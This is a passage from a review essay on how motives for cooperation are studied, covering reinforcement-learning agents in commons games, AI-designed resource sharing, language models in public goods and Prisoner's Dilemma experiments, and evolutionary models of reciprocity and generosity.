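By the end of training, these penalties were small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues infer that the agents had not acquired a preference for cleaning, and that the penalty mainly helped the group discover that a clean river produces more apples. Small penalties don't establish this, though it may be right. Drivers who are never fined for speeding may still drive slowly because of the fine. Switching the penalty off after training, while the agents kept learning, would show whether they still needed it.

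In the agents' anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to what each agent could observe of the others' cleaning. The agents cleaned less, which is unsurprising because the researchers had built them to respond to identifiability, through a penalty that depends on this information. The patterns of turn-taking and territory are a better test because nobody had specified them.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report of the same experiment, credited the reputation motive with producing these patterns in people too. The 2025 paper more cautiously presents reputation as one mechanism that reproduces the human results, and allows that others might too.

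### Does anonymity rule out fairness?

Hughes and colleagues argue that their rivals' agents would fail this test. Inequity-averse agents respond to how rewards are distributed, not to who receives them, so hiding identities shouldn't change their behaviour. It also shouldn't change the behaviour of agents that copy the group's general level of helpfulness. If this is correct, fairness about payoffs can't explain why people cleaned less when they were anonymous.

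The researchers did not run those agents in the anonymous condition, but the argument is sound for agents that receive everyone's score directly. It is much weaker for people, whose screens showed only their own earnings. A fair-minded player had to work out who was ahead by noticing who was cleaning and who was eating, and the coloured bars made that far easier. The anonymous condition hid the bars as well as the identities, so it hid most of the evidence of inequality. It would have left a conditional cooperator just as unsure whether the others were doing their part.

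Fairness can also explain the result through punishment. In both conditions, a player could give up 4 points to take 40 from someone else. At that ratio, Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that a lone contributor in a group of five gains from punishing a free rider if his envy weight is above 0.67. In their distribution, 40% of people have that much envy, and 92% of random groups of five would include at least one of them. But when the other four players look identical, he may mistakenly punish one who has just been cleaning the river. Both a theory of payoff-based fairness and a theory in which selfish players clean to avoid fines can therefore predict that anonymity reduces cleaning.

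The best evidence that reputation motivates people comes from a questionnaire. Participants rated how much they cared what others thought of their cleaning on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. This fits the reputation account well, although a player who was only afraid of a fine would also care what the others thought.

Because the bars measured only cleaning, the experiment also gave the group a norm for what counted as doing one's share. The agents had the same information from the start. Janssen's players, on their grid of tokens, had to settle on a norm themselves.

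Two further conditions would separate most of these explanations. In one, players would see how much each member had cleaned but not which member was which. In the other, they would recognise one another but see no bars. If people cleaned as much in the first condition as in the identifiable one, a concern for reputation would not be necessary to explain their cleaning.

### Predicting people without naming a motive

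In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to imitate the choices of human players, without assuming anything about what those players wanted. They then used the networks to search for a better way to manage a commons.

In their game, a common pool starts with 200 units, which is also the most it can hold. Each round, a manager divides units from the pool among four players. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, and whatever they return grows by 40%. The pool holds steady if the players return 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they receive. Simple rules for dividing the pool did badly:

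- Equal shares reward free riding, because a player who returns nothing gets as much next time as anybody else. Only 5% of groups reached the fortieth and last round with all four players still receiving anything.
- Shares in proportion to what each player last returned permanently exclude anyone who returns nothing. The pool survived in 60% of groups, but never with all four players.

The researchers trained an artificial manager on the imitations, rewarding it for the total that players kept, and then tested it on new people. The pool survived in 65% of groups, and just over half of those groups still had all four players. Players kept more in total than under either simple rule, and their shares were more equal than under the proportional rule.

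The learned policy typically cut off free riders for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. This is closer to the mild penalties Ostrom found among fishers and farmers than to the Grim strategy, which the proportional rule resembles.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that does much the same. It mixes equal and proportional shares, giving equal shares a weight of

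w = (pool/200)²².

With 200 units in the pool, the shares are equal. At 190 units, the weight given to equality is only 32%, and at 180 it is 10%. People did about as well under this rule as under the first learned policy. They earned somewhat more under a retrained version of that policy, but less equally, and they preferred the simple rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may partly explain this preference, because they described how the simple rule worked but gave only the aim of the learned policy.

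The same kind of people exhausted the pool under one rule and sustained it under another. Their restraint fits long-run self-interest, since returning more could bring a larger share later. It also fits reciprocity, because generous offers tended to come before generous returns under the learned policy. The imitations predicted how new groups would behave, even under the simple rule, which the researchers had not used when collecting the training data. But they can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they have no identifiable parameter for greed, guilt or reputation. Fehr and Schmidt's formula names the motives but predicts individuals poorly.

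The game also differs from an ordinary commons such as a fishery, where each crew decides for itself how much to take. Players in the game could keep only what the manager had given them.

### Language models share a lake

Language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further, partly to give replies that people approve of. In most of the studies below, they play without having learned from the game's payoffs, and the points are worth nothing to them. They have also learned from writing about these games. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model's sample reply describes its task as "a classic game theory scenario", identifies it as a public goods game, and notes that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing.

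Much of this research started with GovSim, a simulated commons that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends for good. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean water but keep the same numbers.

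Most of the 15 models ruined the resource in the first month or soon after. The best, GPT-4o, made it last the full 12 months in 53% of runs. When a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit joined, that share fell to 33%.

Greed is a poor explanation for this, because overfishing leaves even a selfish fisher with less. Each of the five fishers gets 20 tons if they all empty the lake at once, but at least 120 if they each take 10 tons a month. A single fisher who takes everything the other four leave in the first month gets 60 tons in total, at most half of what he would have caught by holding back. The lake is therefore a Stag Hunt, in which even a selfish player should show restraint if he trusts the others to do so.

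Piatti and colleagues blame the models' poor results on their failure to work out the long-term effects of their catches, which fits the skill view. The models did much better with a prompt based on "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the prompt, as quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also told each model exactly how much everyone could catch before the resource would shrink, so the models may have needed help with the arithmetic more than the ethics. All of these models are now out of date and their survival rates are of historical interest, but the same ambiguity would affect a test of any newer model.

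### Does reasoning make models selfish?

In 2012, David Rand and colleagues found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more than those who took their time, a result that researchers still dispute. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They compared reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, with non-reasoning models from the same four companies, using 100 trials of each game. Models had 100 points in each game and could give away any amount in the Dictator Game, but had to keep or contribute everything in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game.

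| Model | Share given as dictator | Cooperated in Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% | 96 | 93 |

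The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, although the difference for Claude was slight. GPT-4o also cooperated less when it was made to reason in steps. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first went through 15 steps.

"Greed" is a doubtful name for this behaviour. o1 gave away 42% of its points as a dictator, when it had nothing to gain, yet contributed in only a fifth of the public goods games. A person who behaved like that might be fair-minded but expect the others to free ride, which in Fehr and Schmidt's theory is a good reason to contribute nothing. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern without extended reasoning, giving half as a dictator but almost never cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude with extended thinking gave less than o1 as a dictator but contributed far more often, so differences in kindness alone cannot explain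 the results in the table.

The models also responded to one another. When GPT-4o and o1 played ten rounds together, GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on and o1 contributed more. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer game, adapted from an experiment with people by Gürerk and colleagues. In each of 15 rounds, each agent first chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of that group could spend a token to add one token to another member's earnings or to remove three.

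| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished anyone, so comparing contributions alone would make it look like a better model of a human group than it was. People punished more often than they rewarded. Envy can explain why someone would pay to lower a free rider's earnings, but not why they would pay to reward someone who already earns as much as they do.

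In one explanation, Llama justified contributing all 20 tokens as a way to maximise the project's earnings and, through them, its own. But with seven members in the group, each token it contributed returned only 0.23 of a token to it. This is the mistake that sceptics attribute to people in public goods games. Llama's other stated reason, that contributing might attract rewards, was a better argument.

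### Newer models

The 2026 studies weaken the case that reasoning itself reduces cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or ability to reason. Four leading models from Anthropic all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. The paper cites human averages of about 37% cooperation in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and contributions of about 38% of the endowment in public goods games. These averages fall near the middle of the models' range, but this does not show that the models resemble people, because a different selection of companies would have moved the middle.

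Newer reasoning models also seem to understand the games better. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. It also used a "harmony game" as a check, in which cooperating is best for both the player and the pair. All three models cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not. People fail this kind of check too, as they did in the public goods games where contributing everything earned them the most. A model that reasons well may therefore be a worse stand-in for a person, because it doesn't make the mistakes that confused people make.

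*Avalon-M1* (2026) tracked how one small model's cooperation changed during training. The developers rewarded the model for collective results, but not in the games they used to test it. Its contributions to a public good peaked at step 100 of training, collapsed by step 150, and had only partly recovered by step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed near the maximum throughout.

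In a stag hunt, the same model chose the stag less and less often after step 100, while its written reasoning grew from about 700 words to 1,100. The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to nearly 100%, but mentions of self-interest did not increase. On this evidence, the model became more cautious rather than greedier, so increasing trust would do more to restore cooperation than increasing kindness.

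### What a language model's choice can show about people

Written reasons like these are easier to collect than a person's, but they may not be what caused the choice. A model that explains its contribution in terms of fairness was trained on text in which many people do the same. Li and Shirado warn that models need not follow human patterns of thought, and suggest that the early generosity may come from training that rewards replies people like.

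This makes language models weaker evidence about motives than the simpler agents in Clean Up. When an agent trained from scratch begins to clean after researchers add one term to its reward, they know that the term caused the change. GPT-4o was not given a known weight for guilt or reputation. If it contributes about as much as people do, it may have absorbed a human norm, recalled the results of published experiments, misread the payoffs, or learned to sound agreeable.

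Language models can make choices that look generous by continuing familiar patterns of language, without any formula that weighs their own payoff against other people's. This makes the "logic of appropriateness" more plausible as a mechanism for human choices, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

Language models are more useful for improving experiments. A researcher can give the same model the same game a thousand times and change one sentence of the instructions, which is impossible with a person, who would remember the last attempt. If calling the pool a "group project" doubles contributions, the researcher knows to test that wording on people. The method works less well where cooperation takes time and skill. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), four language models play a game much like Clean Up, but each round they only choose between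 cleaning and harvesting. The players in London had to notice the dirt, leave the apples and walk to the river, and somebody else might have cleaned it before they arrived.

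## Could the dispositions behind cooperation have evolved?

Cooperation, like eating, needs two explanations. People eat because they are hungry, and they get hungry because ancestors who felt no hunger left fewer descendants. For cooperation, the first explanation is the motive that leads a person to cooperate, such as guilt, hope of later gain or respect for a rule. The second is why people with that motive did not leave fewer descendants than people without it. A person's kindness can be sincere even if it evolved because it helped his ancestors reproduce.

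But the second answer limits the first. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a guilt-prone person who is ahead will give up money even to someone who never helps him. If earning more helps people raise children or leads others to copy them, people like him should become rarer unless guilt brings them something in return. Someone who cooperates only with cooperators loses much less. So anyone who proposes a motive should be able to explain how it could have survived.

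### When defection makes the world poorer

Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, asked which strategies spread when players' choices change the next round. (A stochastic game is another name for a Markov game.) Two players are always in one of two Prisoner's Dilemmas. Cooperating costs 1 in both, and gives the partner 2 in the rich state but only 1.2 in the poor one:

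| | R | T | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich state | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Poor state | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1 | 0 |

If both cooperate, they play the next round in the rich state. If either defects, they play it in the poor one.

The simulated population has 100 members. Each follows a simple rule for what to do after each possible outcome of the previous round, and makes a mistake once in a thousand moves. Everyone plays everyone else. Then one member compares his payoff with another's, and is more likely to copy the other's rule if it earned more. Occasionally someone tries a new rule at random.

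Populations that stayed permanently in either of the two states cooperated little. When the players' choices determined the state, the population moved to almost full cooperation. The successful rule was "win-stay, lose-shift", which Bertrand and colleagues' learners also found, under the name Pavlov. A player following this rule cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round.

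To see why it succeeds, suppose two players follow this rule in the rich state and one of them defects once. In the next round both defect, and in the round after that both cooperate again. These are his earnings over the three rounds:

| | Keeps cooperating | Defects once |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the rich state | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Always in the poor state | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 1.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.4 |
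| Choices set the state | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.2 |

A player who defects breaks even in a permanently rich world, so nothing discourages him from defecting. When the players' choices determine the state, he has to restore cooperation with his partner in the poor state, and defecting leaves him 0.8 worse off.

Hilbe and colleagues give a general condition. Let b₁ and b₂ be the benefits of cooperation in the rich and poor states and c its cost. Let q₂ be the chance that the next state is rich after both cooperate, and q₀ the chance after both defect. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium among very patient players if

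(2q₂ − q₀)b₁ + (1 − 2q₂ + q₀)b₂ ≥ 2c.

What happens after only one player defects does not appear in the formula, because both players defect in the following round and earn nothing in either state. With fixed rules for changing the state, there are eight possible worlds, which form four pairs:

| After both cooperate | After both defect | Left side (must reach 2) | Where players spent most time | Did cooperation evolve? |
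|---|---|---|---|---|
| rich | poor | 2.8 | rich | yes |
| rich | rich | 2.0 | rich | no |
| poor | rich | 0.4 | rich | no |
| poor | poor | 1.2 | poor | no |

A resource that rewards restraint is therefore not enough. It must also suffer when nobody shows any.

How easily the resource suffers matters too. In a version with four players, each can contribute 1 to a pool, which grows by some factor before the players share it equally. That factor depends on how many contributed in the last round:

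| Harm to the resource | Factor after 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 contributors | Cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as anyone defects | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 0.54 |
| Gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% | 0.46 |
| Only when everyone defects | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% | 0.40 |
| None | 1.6 throughout | 15% | 0.09 |

The players with the most fragile resource earned the most, because exploiting the others was never worth the risk. When cooperation in the poor state only sometimes restored the rich one, players earned the most when the chance of recovery was intermediate.

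These results agree with Vespa and Wilson's experiment, in which people resisted a strong temptation much better when their choices set the game's state. But the contrast with unchanging games holds only for extremely long games, in which a single mistake eventually ends cooperation between any pair playing Grim. When the game had a 1% to 10% chance of ending after each round, Grim sustained substantial cooperation in all three worlds, including the two that never changed.

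The model also contains strategies but no motives. A player who follows win-stay, lose-shift could be calculating, fair-minded or acting from habit.

### Letting the motives evolve

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let agents' motives evolve by selection. They used Cleanup and Harvest, the river and orchard games in which Hughes and colleagues had tested agents with built-in guilt and envy. A tiny neural network converted the number of apples each player had recently eaten into an extra reward, which could be positive or negative. An agent learned by trial and error from its apples plus this reward. Over a much longer period, the networks mutated and the more successful ones replaced the others, so nobody chose their weights by hand.

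The population had 50 agents, five of which played at a time. Wang and colleagues varied who played together and what counted as success:

| Source of the extra reward | Partners | Success of the motive depends on | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | random | – | about 0 | about 400 |
| Each agent's own network | random | own score | no better | moderately better |
| Each agent's own network | similarly cooperative | own score | very good | very good |
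| One network for all five | random | group's total score | very good | very good |

(The 400 in Harvest is what a group gets by picking apples as fast as it can.)

An example explains the second row. Suppose a motive makes an agent give up one apple to clean the river, and the cleaning produces three apples that five agents share equally. The cleaner gets back 0.6 of an apple, so it loses 0.4, while each of the others gains 0.6. If all five have the motive, each gives up one apple and gets three. The motive therefore helps the group, but agents without it do better than those with it, so it dies out.

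Sorting agents by how cooperative they were had the same effect, but only if they also had social motives. Without the extra reward from those motives, sorted agents did no better than unsorted ones, because they still learned only from the apples they ate, and cleaning produced none for them directly.

This is a problem for the idea that people inherit inequity aversion as Fehr and Schmidt describe it. Their theory depends on people who feel a lot of guilt, which benefits others but leaves the guilty person worse off. For guilt to spread, people who feel it would have to associate with one another, share in their group's success or failure, or benefit in some way the simulation left out, such as by gaining a good reputation. Envy may survive more easily, because fining a rival in these games only slightly reduces an agent's own reward. In Harvest, agents with individually evolved motives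 fined each other more than agents that shared a motive based on past rewards.

The motives that evolved also differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding, which is closer to altruism than to a dislike of inequality. Harvest produced a more complicated motive, with two strong, opposing components. People inherit one set of dispositions that they use in all the dilemmas they face, so evidence that each game favours a different motive counts against the idea that people inherit a single pair of weights.

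The simulation is a poor model of genes, however. In the successful version with random partners, the researchers gave all five players the same motive, so no free rider could be born into the group. Agents also inherited behaviour that earlier agents had learned, whereas genes do not pass on learned behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that in humans the shared network could represent a cultural norm, which spreads when groups that hold it do well. On that reading, the experiment is better evidence that a norm of helping could spread than that people are born inclined to help.

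### Generosity towards strangers

People tip waiters in countries they never expect to visit again. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* uses this example to introduce a long dispute about why such generosity persists if natural selection removes habits that leave people worse off. The waiter is not a relative, he can't return the favour, and nobody at home will hear about the tip. Giving in anonymous dictator games raises the same puzzle.

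One answer is that people cooperate because of dispositions that evolved in a different setting and do not suit the present one. Qirko, in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, describes the many researchers who hold that all human cooperation should be explained by helping relatives, exchanging favours or advertising one's qualities. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and met the same neighbours for decades. People whose minds evolved in those conditions may treat a stranger in a laboratory as somebody they will see again. This fits the finding that beginners in repeated games barely respond to how likely another round is.

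Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that generosity towards strangers need not be a misfiring of an evolved disposition. People can never be certain that they won't meet someone again, and cheating someone who turns out to be a neighbour forfeits years of exchange, while being kind to a stranger who disappears wastes only one favour.

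In their simulation, 500 agents meet in pairs, and half the pairs meet only once. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Each agent sees an imperfect clue about whether it will meet its partner again, and correctly works out which is more likely. The trait that evolves over 10,000 generations is how often an agent cooperates when it believes the meeting is one-shot.

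If that belief is right, cooperating costs the agent 1. If it is wrong and the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating for n rounds earns 2n, while defecting earns 3 once. Cooperation therefore pays if the chance of a longer relationship with such a partner is above

1/(2n − 2).

| Chance that an apparently one-shot meeting is repeated | Average rounds if repeated | Chance needed | Cooperation that evolved |
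|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | 5.6% | 96% |
| 7% | 10 | 5.6% | 47% |

In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe that a meeting was one-shot could evolve. They became very reluctant to believe this. They cooperated in about 60% of one-shot meetings and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

McNally and Tanner objected that defectors in this model never switch to cooperating. A hesitant player could defect first and cooperate later if the partner turned up again. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and colleagues concede that this would weaken selection for generosity, but say it would not reverse it. The second claim is too confident. With a 16% chance of meeting again, cooperating is the better choice only if a player loses more than five times as much by wrongly defecting as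 by wrongly cooperating. The loss from wrongly defecting may be smaller than that if an early defection is easy to repair.

In *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) make the related criticism that agents in this kind of model cannot adjust when they learn more about how long a relationship will last. They also show that the evolved behaviour is what an unbiased, rational player would choose, as the arithmetic above suggests. So the model justifies generosity when there is a real chance of meeting again. That chance is close to zero in a laboratory with anonymous partners, so Delton and colleagues can explain giving there only if people doubt what the experimenter tells them, or act as though they do. Their theory is then hard to distinguish from the idea that giving is a misfiring habit.

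The third answer is competition between cultural groups, which Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich have championed. Groups develop different norms, and those whose norms require members to help one another, and to punish members who don't, grow at the expense of the rest. Migration quickly blurs genetic differences between neighbouring groups, but newcomers can adopt local customs, so cultural differences last longer. Punishment helps as well, because punishers give up very little once almost everybody obeys, whereas helpers always give something up. Selection within the group therefore works only weakly against punishers.

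Supporters of this view cite the games that Henrich and colleagues ran in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half, and were higher where people traded more in markets. The uncertainty theory does not obviously predict this. If generosity comes from the chance of meeting again, it should be greatest in small villages where people rarely deal with strangers. A defender of the theory could reply that trading teaches people how profitable dealing with strangers can be.

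Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, argued that uncertainty explains why people have a psychology for norms, but not why they cooperate in one-shot games. In a commentary, Delton and Krasnow (2014) called his work an independent replication of their result. They maintain that selection among cultures is an unnecessary complication. The two sides therefore disagree even about what Zefferman's simulations found.

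Group competition is not needed to explain a first friendly move. It seems more useful for explaining why people follow a costly rule that helps nobody, as Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's participants did, since following such a rule would not win them a partner. The two theories are also compatible, and both may be needed. *Super-additive cooperation*, a talk abstract from the University of Lausanne, reports that neither repeated interaction nor group competition reliably supports cooperation on its own when people can choose how much to give. This is a serious weakness in both theories, because most models allow only two choices.

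### Learners in place of imitators

Most evolutionary models, including that of Hilbe and colleagues, assume that people copy whoever earns more. But fishers may not know what their neighbours earn, and someone with a rowing boat can't fish the way a trawler crew does. Barfuss and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, consider the assumption reasonable when everyone has the same options and payoffs, but harder to justify when people differ or can't see what others do.

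*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which imitation accounted for about 62% of strategic choices, leaving about 38% unexplained. Other experiments suggest that people often respond to what others do rather than to what those others earn. A growing number of researchers therefore replace the imitators in their models with agents that learn from their own rewards.

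Replacing imitation with individual learning can make cooperation easier to achieve. Zheng and colleagues describe a public goods game between neighbours on a grid in which Q-learners began to cooperate at a substantially lower return on contributions than imitators did. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Q-learners cooperated most when they gave weight to both past experience and future rewards, using win-stay, lose-shift. This rule therefore succeeds whether players copy one another or learn alone, so Hilbe and colleagues' result is less likely to depend on imitation. Valuing future rewards helped these learners but not the agents in Gathering, which could not base their choices on earlier events.

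Learning can also find strategies to test in evolutionary models. Su and colleagues used learning agents to discover a strategy that bases each move on the previous two rounds. It beat most known strategies one-on-one and then took over evolving populations.

But learning during a lifetime doesn't explain where the learner's motives came from. Slimane Dridi and Erol Akçay's *Learning to Cooperate* (2018) models pairs who learn from repeated games while the satisfaction they take in each outcome evolves over generations. The motives that tended to last made mutual cooperation feel good and being exploited feel bad. Selfish motives also did well, but purely unselfish ones survived only under special conditions. This result fits the mixture of conditional cooperators and free riders in experiments better than universal guilt would, and the model doesn't require competition between groups.

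In *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, Barfuss and colleagues argue for joining these traditions more generally, because theories of how cooperation evolves often leave out the complexity of individuals and of their surroundings. The supplement's main example is a group of learners whose environment can collapse. Whether the group learns to cooperate can depend on how its members behaved at the start, so two groups with the same inherited dispositions and identical lakes could end up differently, and one might keep its fish while the other loses them. A small change in conditions can also tip a group abruptly from one outcome to the other, and restoring the old conditions may not restore the old behaviour. Barfuss's dissertation, *Learning dynamics and decision paradigms in social-ecological dilemmas*, finds conditions in which agents prefer suffering together in a ruined environment to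 cooperating in a prosperous one.
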